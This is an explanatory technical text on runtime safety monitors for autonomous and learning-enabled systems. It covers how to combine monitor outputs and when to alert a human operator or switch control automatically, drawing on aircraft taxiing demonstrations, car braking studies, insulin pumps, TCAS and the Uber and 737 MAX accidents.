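*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids the need for two channels to fail independently by making them very different. One is ordinary and presumably contains faults. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may plausibly contain none. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state.

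If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails to respond to a hazard. If it isn't, the worst case is that it fails every time the ordinary channel does. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, state the resulting bound:

P(system fails) ≤ P(ordinary channel fails) × P(simple channel is not perfect).

The second factor is the probability that the simple channel contains any fault, not the rate at which it fails. For example, if the ordinary channel misses 5% of hazards and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the system misses at most 0.05% of hazards. Multiplying the two figures is valid because the result allows for an imperfect simple channel missing every hazard that the ordinary channel misses.

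Multiplying the average estimates can understate the risk when the same doubt affects both the ordinary channel's miss rate and the simple channel's chance of being imperfect. Suppose the specification is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, the ordinary channel misses 1% of hazards and the simple one is certainly perfect. If it is bad, the ordinary channel misses 9% and the simple one has a 2% chance of being imperfect. The averages are 5% and 1%, which multiply to 0.05%. The correct bound on the chance that both channels miss a hazard is half of 9% × 2%, or 0.09%, almost twice as high.

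For the taxiing aircraft, the argument applies better to the monitors' logic than to their sensors. A program that compares a number with 1.0 might well be perfect, but it will still miss the drift if the number comes from a satellite receiver that is off by a metre.

### Choosing one monitor: the Collins taxiing demonstration

Voting on yes-or-no reports discards useful information. Suppose monitor A estimates that the aircraft is 0.3 m from the centreline and monitor B estimates 1.2 m, each with a typical error of 0.1 m. Under a two-of-three rule, this counts as only one report, so the system takes no action, even though the estimates are so far apart that at least one is almost certainly wrong. A designer who keeps the estimates and their likely errors can use the better one.

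Collins Aerospace combined monitors' outputs into one decision in the taxiing demonstration that Cofer describes. The company worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and says the team built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Three monitors estimated the cross-track error by conventional methods, and a fourth checked the input of the neural network that guided the aircraft.

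| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the velocity measured by GPS | Preferred when available and more accurate than vision |
| Computer vision | Detects the centreline from edges and patterns | Replaces GPS when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error; also resets the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best GPS or vision estimate | Used when neither GPS nor vision is available |
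| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | Helps decide when to lift a temporary order to slow or halt |

A *monitor selector* continually picks the position monitor with the highest confidence. A *contingency manager* then gives one of three orders:

- NORMAL leaves the neural network in charge of guidance.
- SLOW reduces the aircraft's speed.
- HALT stops it.

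The aircraft's current position and its predicted stopping position can each trigger SLOW or HALT. SLOW helps the network and also gives the monitors time to reduce their own uncertainty, for example by finding the painted line again. The team intended this to prevent unnecessary stops on the runway.

The team used software tools to generate the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, and to produce proofs that the generated code satisfies those specifications. Concentrating on these two components made sense because every decision passes through them and a fault in either could defeat all the monitors.

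The team tested the system with two networks they had deliberately trained badly. One had seen only morning images and had to taxi the aircraft at 4 pm, and the other had seen only afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The system intervened in both cases, and Cofer reports that it kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the parts work together against a real kind of training defect. But two networks are too few to establish how often the system would miss a drift or stop the aircraft needlessly, and neither test involved a faulty monitor.

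The selector is most useful for keeping some position estimate available. It does not reduce misses as voting does, because it uses only one position monitor at a time, and the other two cannot correct that monitor's errors. The selector relies on each monitor's estimate of its own error, so it will choose a monitor that is wrong if that estimate is low enough.

The monitors also pass errors to each other. If the vision monitor follows the wrong runway marking and then resets the GPS position, the GPS monitor will have the same error. The inertial monitor will have it too if it takes its starting position from either of them. An engineer should therefore not multiply the three monitors' miss rates, even though they use different sensors. One precaution would be to accept a reset only if it is within the expected GPS error.

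Selection can fail, as it did on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. According to Rushby, two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the one judged "healthiest" sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the chosen one could not send anything to the data bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. Two engines lost power although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The backup systems did not take over because they would start only if both computers had failed. Rushby suggests monitoring the result as well, with a rule such as requiring the pumps to run at least once an hour. For the taxiing aircraft, an equivalent check would be whether it slows down after a SLOW order.

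*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later Collins demonstration that used runtime assurance to avoid other aircraft, again with an intentionally defective neural network. Its selector chose between two flight plans, a problem in the same category as switching among controllers.

A system can check whether several estimates are consistent instead of selecting one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals. A neural network locates features in the camera image and gives an uncertainty for each. The system calculates the aircraft's position from these features, then compares each feature's measured location with where it should appear from that position. Differences much larger than the stated uncertainties suggest that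 something is wrong. This check would expose the conflict between 0.3 m and 1.2 m, but not an error that shifts all the measurements consistently.

### Composing calibrated confidences

The methods so far combine estimates of one quantity. A designer may also need to combine monitors of different assumptions behind a safety proof, for example that the brakes work as modelled and that the position estimate is accurate. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a method with three steps:

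1. Prove that the system is safe under stated assumptions, and write down the logical formula that connects them. The formula may require all the assumptions, or accept either of two redundant sensors.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that gives a probability that it holds, and calibrate that probability against data.
3. Combine the probabilities into one, using a function that suits the formula.

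A monitor's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the assumption holds. For example, the assumption should hold 80% of the times that the monitor gives a confidence of 0.8. Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. A monitor that always gave the assumption's long-run average rate of holding would be calibrated, but it could not distinguish a safe moment from a dangerous one.

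The formula matters because an assumption may be relevant only some of the time. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Once its detector has found an obstacle, the assumption that the detector doesn't overlook obstacles no longer matters for that encounter. If the monitor still required that assumption, the monitor's confidence would be needlessly low.

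If safety requires two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine their probabilities is to multiply them. Two independent assumptions that each hold with probability 0.9 both hold with probability 0.81. If they are not independent, that probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. Averaging is riskier, because confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 average to 0.5 even though one assumption has almost certainly failed. Multiplying them gives less than 0.05.

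The researchers also proved that the combined confidence differs from the true chance of safety by at most *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ on average. The term *e*₁ is an upper limit on the chance that the real system is safe when it behaves in a way that the model can't explain, and *e*₂ is an upper limit on the chance that the model is safe when an assumption fails. The term *e*₃ is the combined monitor's average calibration error for the assumptions. If the three are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, a reported confidence may be wrong by up to 0.20 on average. Even very well-calibrated monitors can therefore predict safety poorly if the system often stays safe when the assumptions fail.

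They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, which they ran 2,002 times, an underpowered car had to gain enough speed to reach the top of a hill within 110 time steps. In the second, which they ran 194 times, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 m and 50 m from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that one of its fins would stick. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling safe cases from unsafe ones.

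| Confidence used | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First assumption monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Every combination did better than either monitor alone, although most of the gains were small for the underwater vehicle. The last two methods learn from data on both monitors and both assumptions together. The product needs no such data, so separate teams can develop and calibrate the monitors. Good discrimination did not guarantee good calibration. For the car, the Bayesian method's confidence was wrong by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.13 for the product.

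Overconfidence is the dangerous error because it hides a hazard, so the researchers also recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for it. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's average overconfidence even in its worst range of outputs. For the car, it made almost no difference, because one monitor became less reliable when its confidence was above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety. They would then not be the only trigger for an automatic switch, but a low confidence could still alert an operator or slow the aircraft down.

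The bounds for combined monitors also cover only two assumptions at a time and require the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. The researchers found this approximately true in their simulations, but in service one cause can affect several assumptions at once. Murky water, for instance, can make the underwater vehicle's detector overlook obstacles, report nonexistent ones and misjudge distances. The earlier position paper therefore recommends monitoring all the assumptions about one component together.

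### An early warning and a later check

Monitors may also differ in when they can detect trouble. *RADICS*, by Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, pairs an early monitor with a late one. The early, *white-box* monitor estimates whether the AI controller is likely to make mistakes, ideally by examining the controller's certainty in its decision. The late, *black-box* monitor measures how close the whole system is to breaking a limit.

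The two monitors have unequal authority. Near the safety limit, the black-box monitor always causes a switch to the safe controller. In the "questionable region" further from the limit, the white-box monitor lets a confident AI controller continue right up to the black-box threshold but triggers the switch sooner for an uncertain one. If the white-box monitor misses a problem, the system performs worse for a while, but the black-box monitor should still keep it safe.

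This design requires a safe controller, or at least one whose risk people already accept. It also requires that no single decision by the AI controller can cause total failure. Wheatman and colleagues think this second condition probably excludes self-driving cars. The design suits systems that deteriorate gradually, such as road traffic.

They tested the design on simulated traffic lights at four junctions. The safe controller changed the lights on a fixed timer. The AI controller had trained with 500 vehicles an hour arriving on each of eight roads, and it performed about 10% better than the timer in those conditions. The black-box monitor triggered a switch when the average speed fell below 4 m/s. Every ten seconds, the white-box monitor simulated the next 100 seconds of traffic and triggered a switch if it predicted that the average speed would fall below 4 m/s.

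After nearly 17 minutes of normal traffic, the researchers reduced the flow on seven of the eight roads to 100 vehicles an hour for five minutes. The AI controller had not trained on these conditions and performed badly, even though the lighter traffic should have made the task easier.

| Controller | Average speed, whole run (m/s) | During the unusual traffic (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.65 | 5.90 |
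| AI only | 5.53 | 3.42 |
| AI with black-box monitor | 5.76 | 4.66 |
| AI with both monitors | 5.94 | 5.06 |

With only the black-box monitor, the system kept switching between the timer and the AI controller. The timer restored the traffic flow, the AI controller took over again, and the traffic slowed again. The white-box monitor prevented this by predicting that the AI controller would still fail.

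Either monitor could trigger the switch from the AI controller to the safe controller. Switching back required both the measured and the predicted speed to exceed 5 m/s, and at least 60 seconds to pass. Making it harder to switch back makes sense when staying with the safe controller too long only reduces performance somewhat. It would make less sense if the safe controller had stopped an aircraft on an active runway, where each extra minute of waiting might create a new hazard.

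The evidence for RADICS is preliminary because it comes from one small traffic network and one kind of anomaly that the researchers already knew would defeat the AI controller. The white-box monitor in the test only simulated future traffic and did not examine the controller's certainty. The results therefore support combining a forecast with a measurement, but they don't show that a controller's confidence can provide the early warning.

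## Deciding whether a person or the system acts

Once the monitors' outputs are combined into one report, the designer has to decide whether to send it to the operator, to the automatic switch, or to the operator first and the switch later. The same choice rarely suits every problem a machine can have. The taxiing aircraft can drift past its safety limit before most people would react, but its operator has several minutes to respond to fading daylight.

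### Four questions for each hazard

For each hazard and operating point, the designer can work through four questions:

1. Does the time budget allow a human response? The time budget runs from the monitor's report to the last moment at which recovery still works. If too many people would respond after that, the design cannot rely on a person.
2. Does the person have information that the monitors lack? An operator looking out of the window may see that an "obstacle" is a shadow. An operator who sees only the monitor's own output can't tell a false alarm from a real one, so asking for a decision adds delay and no knowledge.
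3. How harmful is a false switch? Slowing down for a few seconds costs little, but stopping on an active runway may cause a collision.
4. Is the recovery reversible? A pump that has paused can start again. A drone that has released its parachute can't resume its flight.

A short time budget rules out relying on a person. With a long one, the choice still depends on the other three answers, as the table shows.

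| Time for a person? | Does the person know more? | False switch | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Mild and reversible | Switch and inform |
| No | Either | Serious or irreversible | Improve the monitor, find a milder recovery, or forbid the operating point |
| Yes | No | Mild and reversible | Switch and inform |
| Yes | No | Serious or irreversible | Give the person an independent view of the hazard, then ask for consent |
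| Yes | Yes | Mild and reversible | Alert, then switch at the last safe moment |
| Yes | Yes | Serious or irreversible | Ask for consent; add a late switch only if a miss would be worse than a false switch |

Drift of the taxiing aircraft belongs in the second row. Even at 5 m/s on a dry runway, the coverage check left only about a centimetre to spare, and the aircraft drifts that far in 0.02 seconds. No operator can respond in that time, and a needless stop is dangerous. The designer could move the hazard to the first row by making the stop less harmful, for example by having air traffic control keep other aircraft off the runway during automatic taxiing. The monitor for unfamiliar images fits the fifth row because the operator can see whether the painted line is visible, and slowing the aircraft does little harm.

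### How much time a person needs

If a monitor reports a hazard 8 seconds before harm would occur and the recovery takes 3 seconds to work, the time budget is 5 seconds. If processing the report and presenting the alert take 0.5 seconds, the operator has 4.5 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and act.

If the median response takes 3 seconds, 4.5 may look comfortable. But response times vary, and the slow responses are the ones that cause accidents. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve, so that a few responses take much longer than the rest. With median *m* and log standard deviation *s*, the chance that a response takes longer than *t* is

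P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If *m* is 3 seconds, *s* is 0.5 and *t* is 4.5 seconds, then ln(1.5)/0.5 is 0.81, and about 21% of responses come too late. The table repeats the calculation for other warning times, and for a group of operators with the same median but more variation.

| Warning before harm | Time left for the operator | Late if *s* = 0.5 | Late if *s* = 0.8 |
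|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 64% | 59% |
| 8 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21% | 31% |
| 10 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 6% | 17% |
| 12 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 2% | 10% |

The two groups have the same median, but with 12 seconds of warning one is late about five times as often as the other, a difference that a designer who measured only the median would miss. The model also assumes that everyone responds eventually. If 5% of operators never respond, perhaps because they are asleep, then about 25% respond late or not at all with 8 seconds of warning, and about 7% with 12. More warning cannot bring the figure below 5%. These response times are invented, and a real design needs measurements from the task itself, such as the takeover times that researchers have recorded for drivers.

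Warning earlier usually causes more false alarms because the monitor has to predict further ahead. For example, a vehicle will pass a parked lorry with 8 m to spare, and its monitor reports a collision whenever it predicts a gap of zero or less. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 m for each second of look-ahead, the standard deviation is 4 m at 8 seconds and 6 m at 12, so the chance of a false alarm rises from 2.3% to 9.1%. The four extra seconds reduce late responses from 21% to 2% but quadruple the false alarms from passes like this one.

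The designer can also put numbers on the third question. Suppose that 10% of reports are real, and that operators correctly ignore every false report but respond too late to 21% of the real ones. Relying on operators would then lead to 21 accidents per 1,000 reports. Automatic switching that always worked would prevent those accidents, but it would also switch control unnecessarily 900 times. It is therefore better only if an accident is at least 43 times as bad as a false switch. A collision is surely that much worse than a brief slowdown, but rolling onto the grass may not be that much worse than stopping in front of a landing aircraft.

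### Alerting first and switching at the last safe moment

If the alert and the switch have separate thresholds, the sequence in the example of the parked lorry would be:

1. At 12 seconds before the predicted collision, the monitor's reading triggers an alert, which reaches the operator half a second later.
2. For the next 8.5 seconds, the operator can brake or steer.
3. At 3.5 seconds, the monitor takes a final reading. If it still predicts a collision, it triggers the switch.
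4. At 3 seconds, the recovery begins.

The early alert has a 9.1% chance of being false. The final reading predicts only 3.5 seconds ahead, so its standard deviation is 1.75 m, and the chance of a false switch is about 2 in a million. The operator therefore gets some false alarms, but the vehicle almost never brakes because of one. When the hazard is real, the vehicle brakes automatically if the operator responds late, as 2% do, or doesn't respond.

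The figure of 2 in a million includes only random prediction errors, which shrink as the vehicle gets closer. But a position sensor that is off by ten metres will probably still be off by ten metres at the final reading. Using one monitor for both the alert and the switch also limits the protection, because if it misses the hazard, it triggers neither.

The last safe moment also depends on conditions. If a wet road lengthens the recovery from 3 seconds to 4, a switch timed for a dry road happens a second too late. Timing the switch for the worst road makes it earlier on every road, which leaves the operator less time and makes false switches more likely. Measuring the grip would avoid this but would require another monitor. Waiting as long as possible still has a large advantage where people deliberately go close to the limit, which is why the F-16's ground collision system starts its recovery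 so late.

### Collision warning and automatic braking in cars

Cars provide the most evidence on this choice, because manufacturers sold many similar models with different equipment. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to an imminent crash with the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Cars with automatic braking generally have the warning too, so the studies compare a warning alone with a warning backed by automatic braking.

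The largest comparison comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool their data. Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, linked equipment records for 47 million vehicles with police crash reports from 13 states. They had no reliable record of how far each car had travelled, so they used quasi-induced exposure, which compares how often cars run into the vehicle ahead with how often other vehicles run into them from behind. The second number stands in for time spent in traffic, since a forward-facing system should not affect it. If cars without the system strike 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with it strike 51, the system has reduced such crashes by 49%.

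Warning plus automatic braking reduced the crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50% for the reduction. Warning alone reduced them by 16%, with an interval of 13% to 20%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a similar difference by another method. Cicchino (2018), in *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic*, compared crashes per insured vehicle year among General Motors cars with and without the optional systems. Cars with warning alone had 17% fewer rear-end crashes, and cars with warning plus braking had 43% fewer. The figures of 27% and one half in IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* come from her earlier study of other makes.

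Large lorries are an exception. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) compares lorries from 62 carriers, which had about 2,000 crashes in more than 2 billion miles. Warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 44%, and automatic braking reduced them by 41%.

| Vehicles | Source | Reduction with warning alone | Reduction with warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
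| Cars, model years 2015–2020, all rear-end crashes | Aukema and colleagues | 16% | 49% |
| The same cars, crashes with injuries | Aukema and colleagues | 19% | 53% |
| General Motors cars, 2013–2015, all rear-end crashes | Cicchino | 17% | 43% |
| The same cars, crashes with injuries | Cicchino | 30% | 64% |
| Large lorries | IIHS | 44% | 41% |

Some of the benefit credited to automatic braking in the General Motors study may come from an earlier warning. The cars with only a warning used a camera that detected vehicles up to 60 m ahead and worked only above 25 mph. The cars with automatic braking had radar that detected vehicles up to about 110 m ahead and worked even at very low speeds. For a car approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s, the radar gives up to about 3.7 seconds of notice, compared with 2 seconds for the camera. Buyers had also chosen the systems as options, and careful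 drivers may be more likely to pay for them. The cars with automatic braking had only 236 rear-end crashes, so the 43% estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 22% to 57%.

Quasi-induced exposure has a different weakness. If automatic braking makes a car stop more sharply, other vehicles may hit it from behind more often, which inflates the count used to measure exposure. If cars with the system were struck 5% more often for this reason, a measured reduction of 49% would correspond to a true one of about 46%. An error of that size would explain only a small part of the gap between 16% and 49%.

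IIHS had not expected the result for lorries, and suggests that it may reflect who drives them and how, or differences between the systems that carriers bought. Professional drivers might respond to warnings more reliably, leaving fewer late responses for automatic braking to make up for, but the study did not test this. The result still shows why a designer should measure the response times of the people who will receive the alerts.

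Other car systems show the same pattern as automatic braking. Cicchino cites her study of reversing crashes, in which a camera with parking-sensor warnings reduced crashes by 42%, and adding automatic rear braking increased the reduction to 78%. For cars that leave the road, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found no significant benefit from a lane departure warning alone. Cars that also steered back towards the lane had 5.3% fewer such crashes, a much smaller reduction than automatic braking achieves in rear-end crashes.

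### Newer figures and the argument over false braking

Almost all new cars now brake automatically, so researchers can no longer easily compare the two designs in them. CollisionWeek's *Automakers Complete Automatic Braking Pledge as NHTSA Proposes Delaying Federal Mandate* (2026) reports that all 20 carmakers that signed a voluntary commitment in 2016 have now met its final target. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) had too few newer cars with only a warning to analyse them separately. It found that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in the 2015–2017 models and by 52% in the 2021–2023 models. Both PARTS studies of these cars recorded which systems the factory fitted but not whether drivers had switched them off, so they probably understate how much a working system reduces crashes.

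Some recent figures add less evidence than they appear to. Europa Press' *Los sistemas ADAS reducen hasta un 50% las colisiones por alcance* (2026) mentions an August 2026 paper that also found a 49% reduction, but the paper probably uses the same evidence as PARTS, since both datasets cover 98 million cars from nine manufacturers. Mazda (2026) publicised an insurance study in which its cars with basic automatic braking had 13% fewer property damage claims, and those with the largest bundle of safety systems had 39% fewer. The study had no group with only a collision warning, and the larger bundles also tended to contain newer technology.

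The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wants automatic braking to handle harder cases. Under its 2024 rule, a car would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the rule's deadline from 2029 to 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems struggle at high speed and in low light.

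NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and 24,000 injuries a year, but carmakers object that it would cause false switches. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* quotes the head of their trade association, who expects the rule to make cars behave unpredictably and erratically. The objection has some basis in physics, because a faster car has to start braking earlier. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start about 1 second before it would reach a stationary vehicle at 31 mph, and about 2 seconds before at 62 mph. At the higher speed, the system therefore has to predict twice as far ahead and leaves the driver less time to steer round the obstacle first.

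False braking already happens in lorries. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking industry article, describes an investigation that the US road safety agency opened in 2023 after 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks. Some had stopped completely in a traffic lane with nothing in front of them. Truckers also blamed false braking on guardrails on bends and shadows under bridges. The article does not give the distance these trucks had covered, which is needed to calculate the rate of false braking.

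### Insulin pumps that alarm and pumps that suspend

Car studies have to allow for possible differences between the buyers of each system, but medical researchers have been able to assign insulin pumps at random. These pumps deliver insulin continuously to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose, which can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. A glucose sensor can trigger an alarm, but a sleeping patient may not hear it, and hypoglycaemia can leave a patient unable to respond. Some pumps therefore also stop delivering insulin automatically.

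Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, randomly assigned 247 patients to two groups for three months. Both groups used insulin pumps with glucose sensors, but in one group the pump also suspended insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a set threshold. Patients in that group had 1.5 episodes of night-time hypoglycaemia a week, compared with 2.2 in the other group, and a measure combining the depth and length of the episodes was 37.5% lower. All four severe episodes occurred in the group without suspension. Long-term average glucose changed about equally in both groups, so the suspensions did not noticeably worsen glucose control.

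Four severe episodes are too few to estimate how much suspension reduces the most serious harm. The researchers also selected patients who had night-time hypoglycaemia during a preliminary period, and other patients would presumably benefit less. Patients in both groups knew which treatment they were receiving, which may have affected their behaviour.

Later pumps suspend insulin when they predict low glucose instead of waiting for it. In the PROLOG trial (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018), 103 people used a pump with predictive suspension for three weeks and an otherwise similar system without it for another three, in random order. The median share of time with low glucose was 2.6% with suspension and 3.2% without. Because each person used both systems, most differences between people don't affect the comparison.

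Ly, Nicholas and colleagues (2013) also found far fewer moderate and severe episodes with automatic suspension, in a randomised trial of 95 patients. But their control group had pumps without sensors, so the trial measured the combined effect of sensor, alarm and suspension, and the benefit of automatic action can't be separated out.

For insulin suspension, the answers to all four questions favour automatic action. A sleeping patient may not respond in time and has no information beyond the sensor's readings. A false suspension usually raises blood glucose only moderately, and the pump can resume delivery. An awake patient may know more, for example that they have just eaten, and can restart the insulin by hand. The same argument would not support a pump that automatically gave a large dose of insulin based on one sensor reading, because nobody can remove the insulin once it has been delivered.

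### Collision advisories in airliners

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders. If two aircraft come dangerously close, it gives each crew a resolution advisory, which is a vertical instruction such as to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. In most airliners the pilot carries out the instruction by hand. Airbus developed a version, which entered service on the A380, in which the autopilot carries it out. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and take over.

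The designers of TCAS assumed that a pilot would begin to respond within 5 seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, reported that only 13% of pilot responses in recorded encounters near Boston met this assumption. In 63% of cases the pilot manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% the aircraft moved in the opposite direction.

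At 1,500 feet per minute, each second of delay reduces vertical separation by 25 feet, so a pilot who responds 4 seconds late loses about 100 feet. An autopilot can remove most of that delay and fly the advisory at the intended rate. But this argument compares pilots' measured behaviour with what the autopilot is designed to do. Unlike the insulin researchers, who randomly assigned patients, airlines have not randomly assigned crews to the two arrangements. Some pilots who moved the "wrong" way may also have had the other aircraft in sight and known it was no threat.

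A person's extra information can be wrong, however. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, near the German-Swiss border, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that a controller had told one crew to descend just before TCAS instructed them to climb. That crew followed the controller and the other crew followed their own TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions. The second question must therefore cover both whether the monitors lack the person's information and whether that information is reliable and current.

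### The Uber test vehicle and the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and after each change it predicted her path without using her earlier tracked movements.

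The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave no alert during that second, and an audible warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any human response to help. Uber's design also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while the test system was driving. The operator had been looking down at her phone and began to steer only just before the collision.

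The vehicle was travelling at about 43 mph when the system recognised the emergency. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced its speed at impact to roughly 15 mph, by a simple estimate that ignores the time brakes take to build up pressure. The one-second pause therefore used up almost all the time when automatic braking could have helped. A pause might have been defensible if the system had alerted the operator several seconds earlier. Without that alert, the design depended on her noticing the hazard herself.

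The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved the opposite arrangement. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

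Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and respond correctly within a few seconds. In both accidents the false reading also set off other warnings, including one that the aircraft was about to stall, so the crews had to sort out several apparent problems at once. Lion Air's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS. A message that the two sensors disagreed should have been available, but on most of these aircraft it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. The Ethiopian crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but couldn't move the stabiliser far enough by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

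| | Uber test vehicle | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring failure | Detected the pedestrian but recognised the danger late | Acted on one false sensor reading |
| Automatic action | Hard braking held back; Volvo's own braking disabled | Repeated nose-down movements |
| Information for the person | No alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Many warnings, none identifying MCAS |
| Assumption about the person | The operator would be watching the road | The crew would diagnose and correct the fault within seconds |

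The Uber and 737 MAX designs both relied on a person to correct the system's errors, without good evidence that the person could do so in time. An engineer might conclude from the Uber crash alone that systems should act automatically, or from the 737 MAX alone that they should leave control to people. Boeing's redesign, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, kept the automatic function but changed the way it failed. The new version compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree strongly. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In terms of the four questions, these changes made false switches rarer, milder and easier to reverse.

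### How developers divide the work

In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers what their systems did when an autonomous component made an error or broke a rule. The 34 answers date from 2019, and respondents could choose several options.

| Response to an error or violation | Share |
|---|---|
| Notify a human operator | 30% |
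| Hand control to the operator | 20% |
| Take autonomous action | 16% |
| Adapt the mission autonomously | 14% |
| Treat it like a system failure | 14% |
| Take control away from the operator | 3% |

The shares add up to nearly 100%, so they are probably shares of all the options chosen, not of the developers. If so, half of the choices passed the problem to a person in some way. One system may still do several of these things, such as notifying the operator while it adapts the mission. The sample was small and came largely from the space industry, where an operator on the ground may have hours to respond to some faults. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, so the results may not describe current practice for learned controllers.

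Developers reported that human-computer interaction caused moderate or major problems for only 9% of the components, compared with 67% for system complexity. This may mean that the alerts worked well, or that the developers had not measured whether operators responded in time.

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues also summarise an established way to describe how work is divided between a person and a computer. It splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and rates each stage from 1 (the person does everything) to 10 (the computer does everything). This is more precise than calling a whole system "automatic". For example, a conventional TCAS gathers and analyses the data and chooses the manoeuvre, but the pilot flies it.

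ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026), numbered F3758-26, helps designers analyse how functions move between a pilot and the aircraft's systems, but does not recommend which functions to assign to each. One of its purposes is to check whether each party's authority matches its responsibilities. In the Uber vehicle, that check would have shown that the operator was responsible for emergency braking but received no timely information about when to brake.

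F3758-26 assumes one pilot in command of one aircraft, although it notes that designers may find the standard useful when one pilot commands several. Handling several aircraft can reduce the time a pilot has to respond to an alert. In the time-budget calculation, if a remote pilot is busy with another aircraft for the first 4 seconds after an alert, a 12-second warning leaves 4.5 seconds to respond, the same as an 8-second warning normally would. Late responses in the earlier example would then rise from 2% to 21%.

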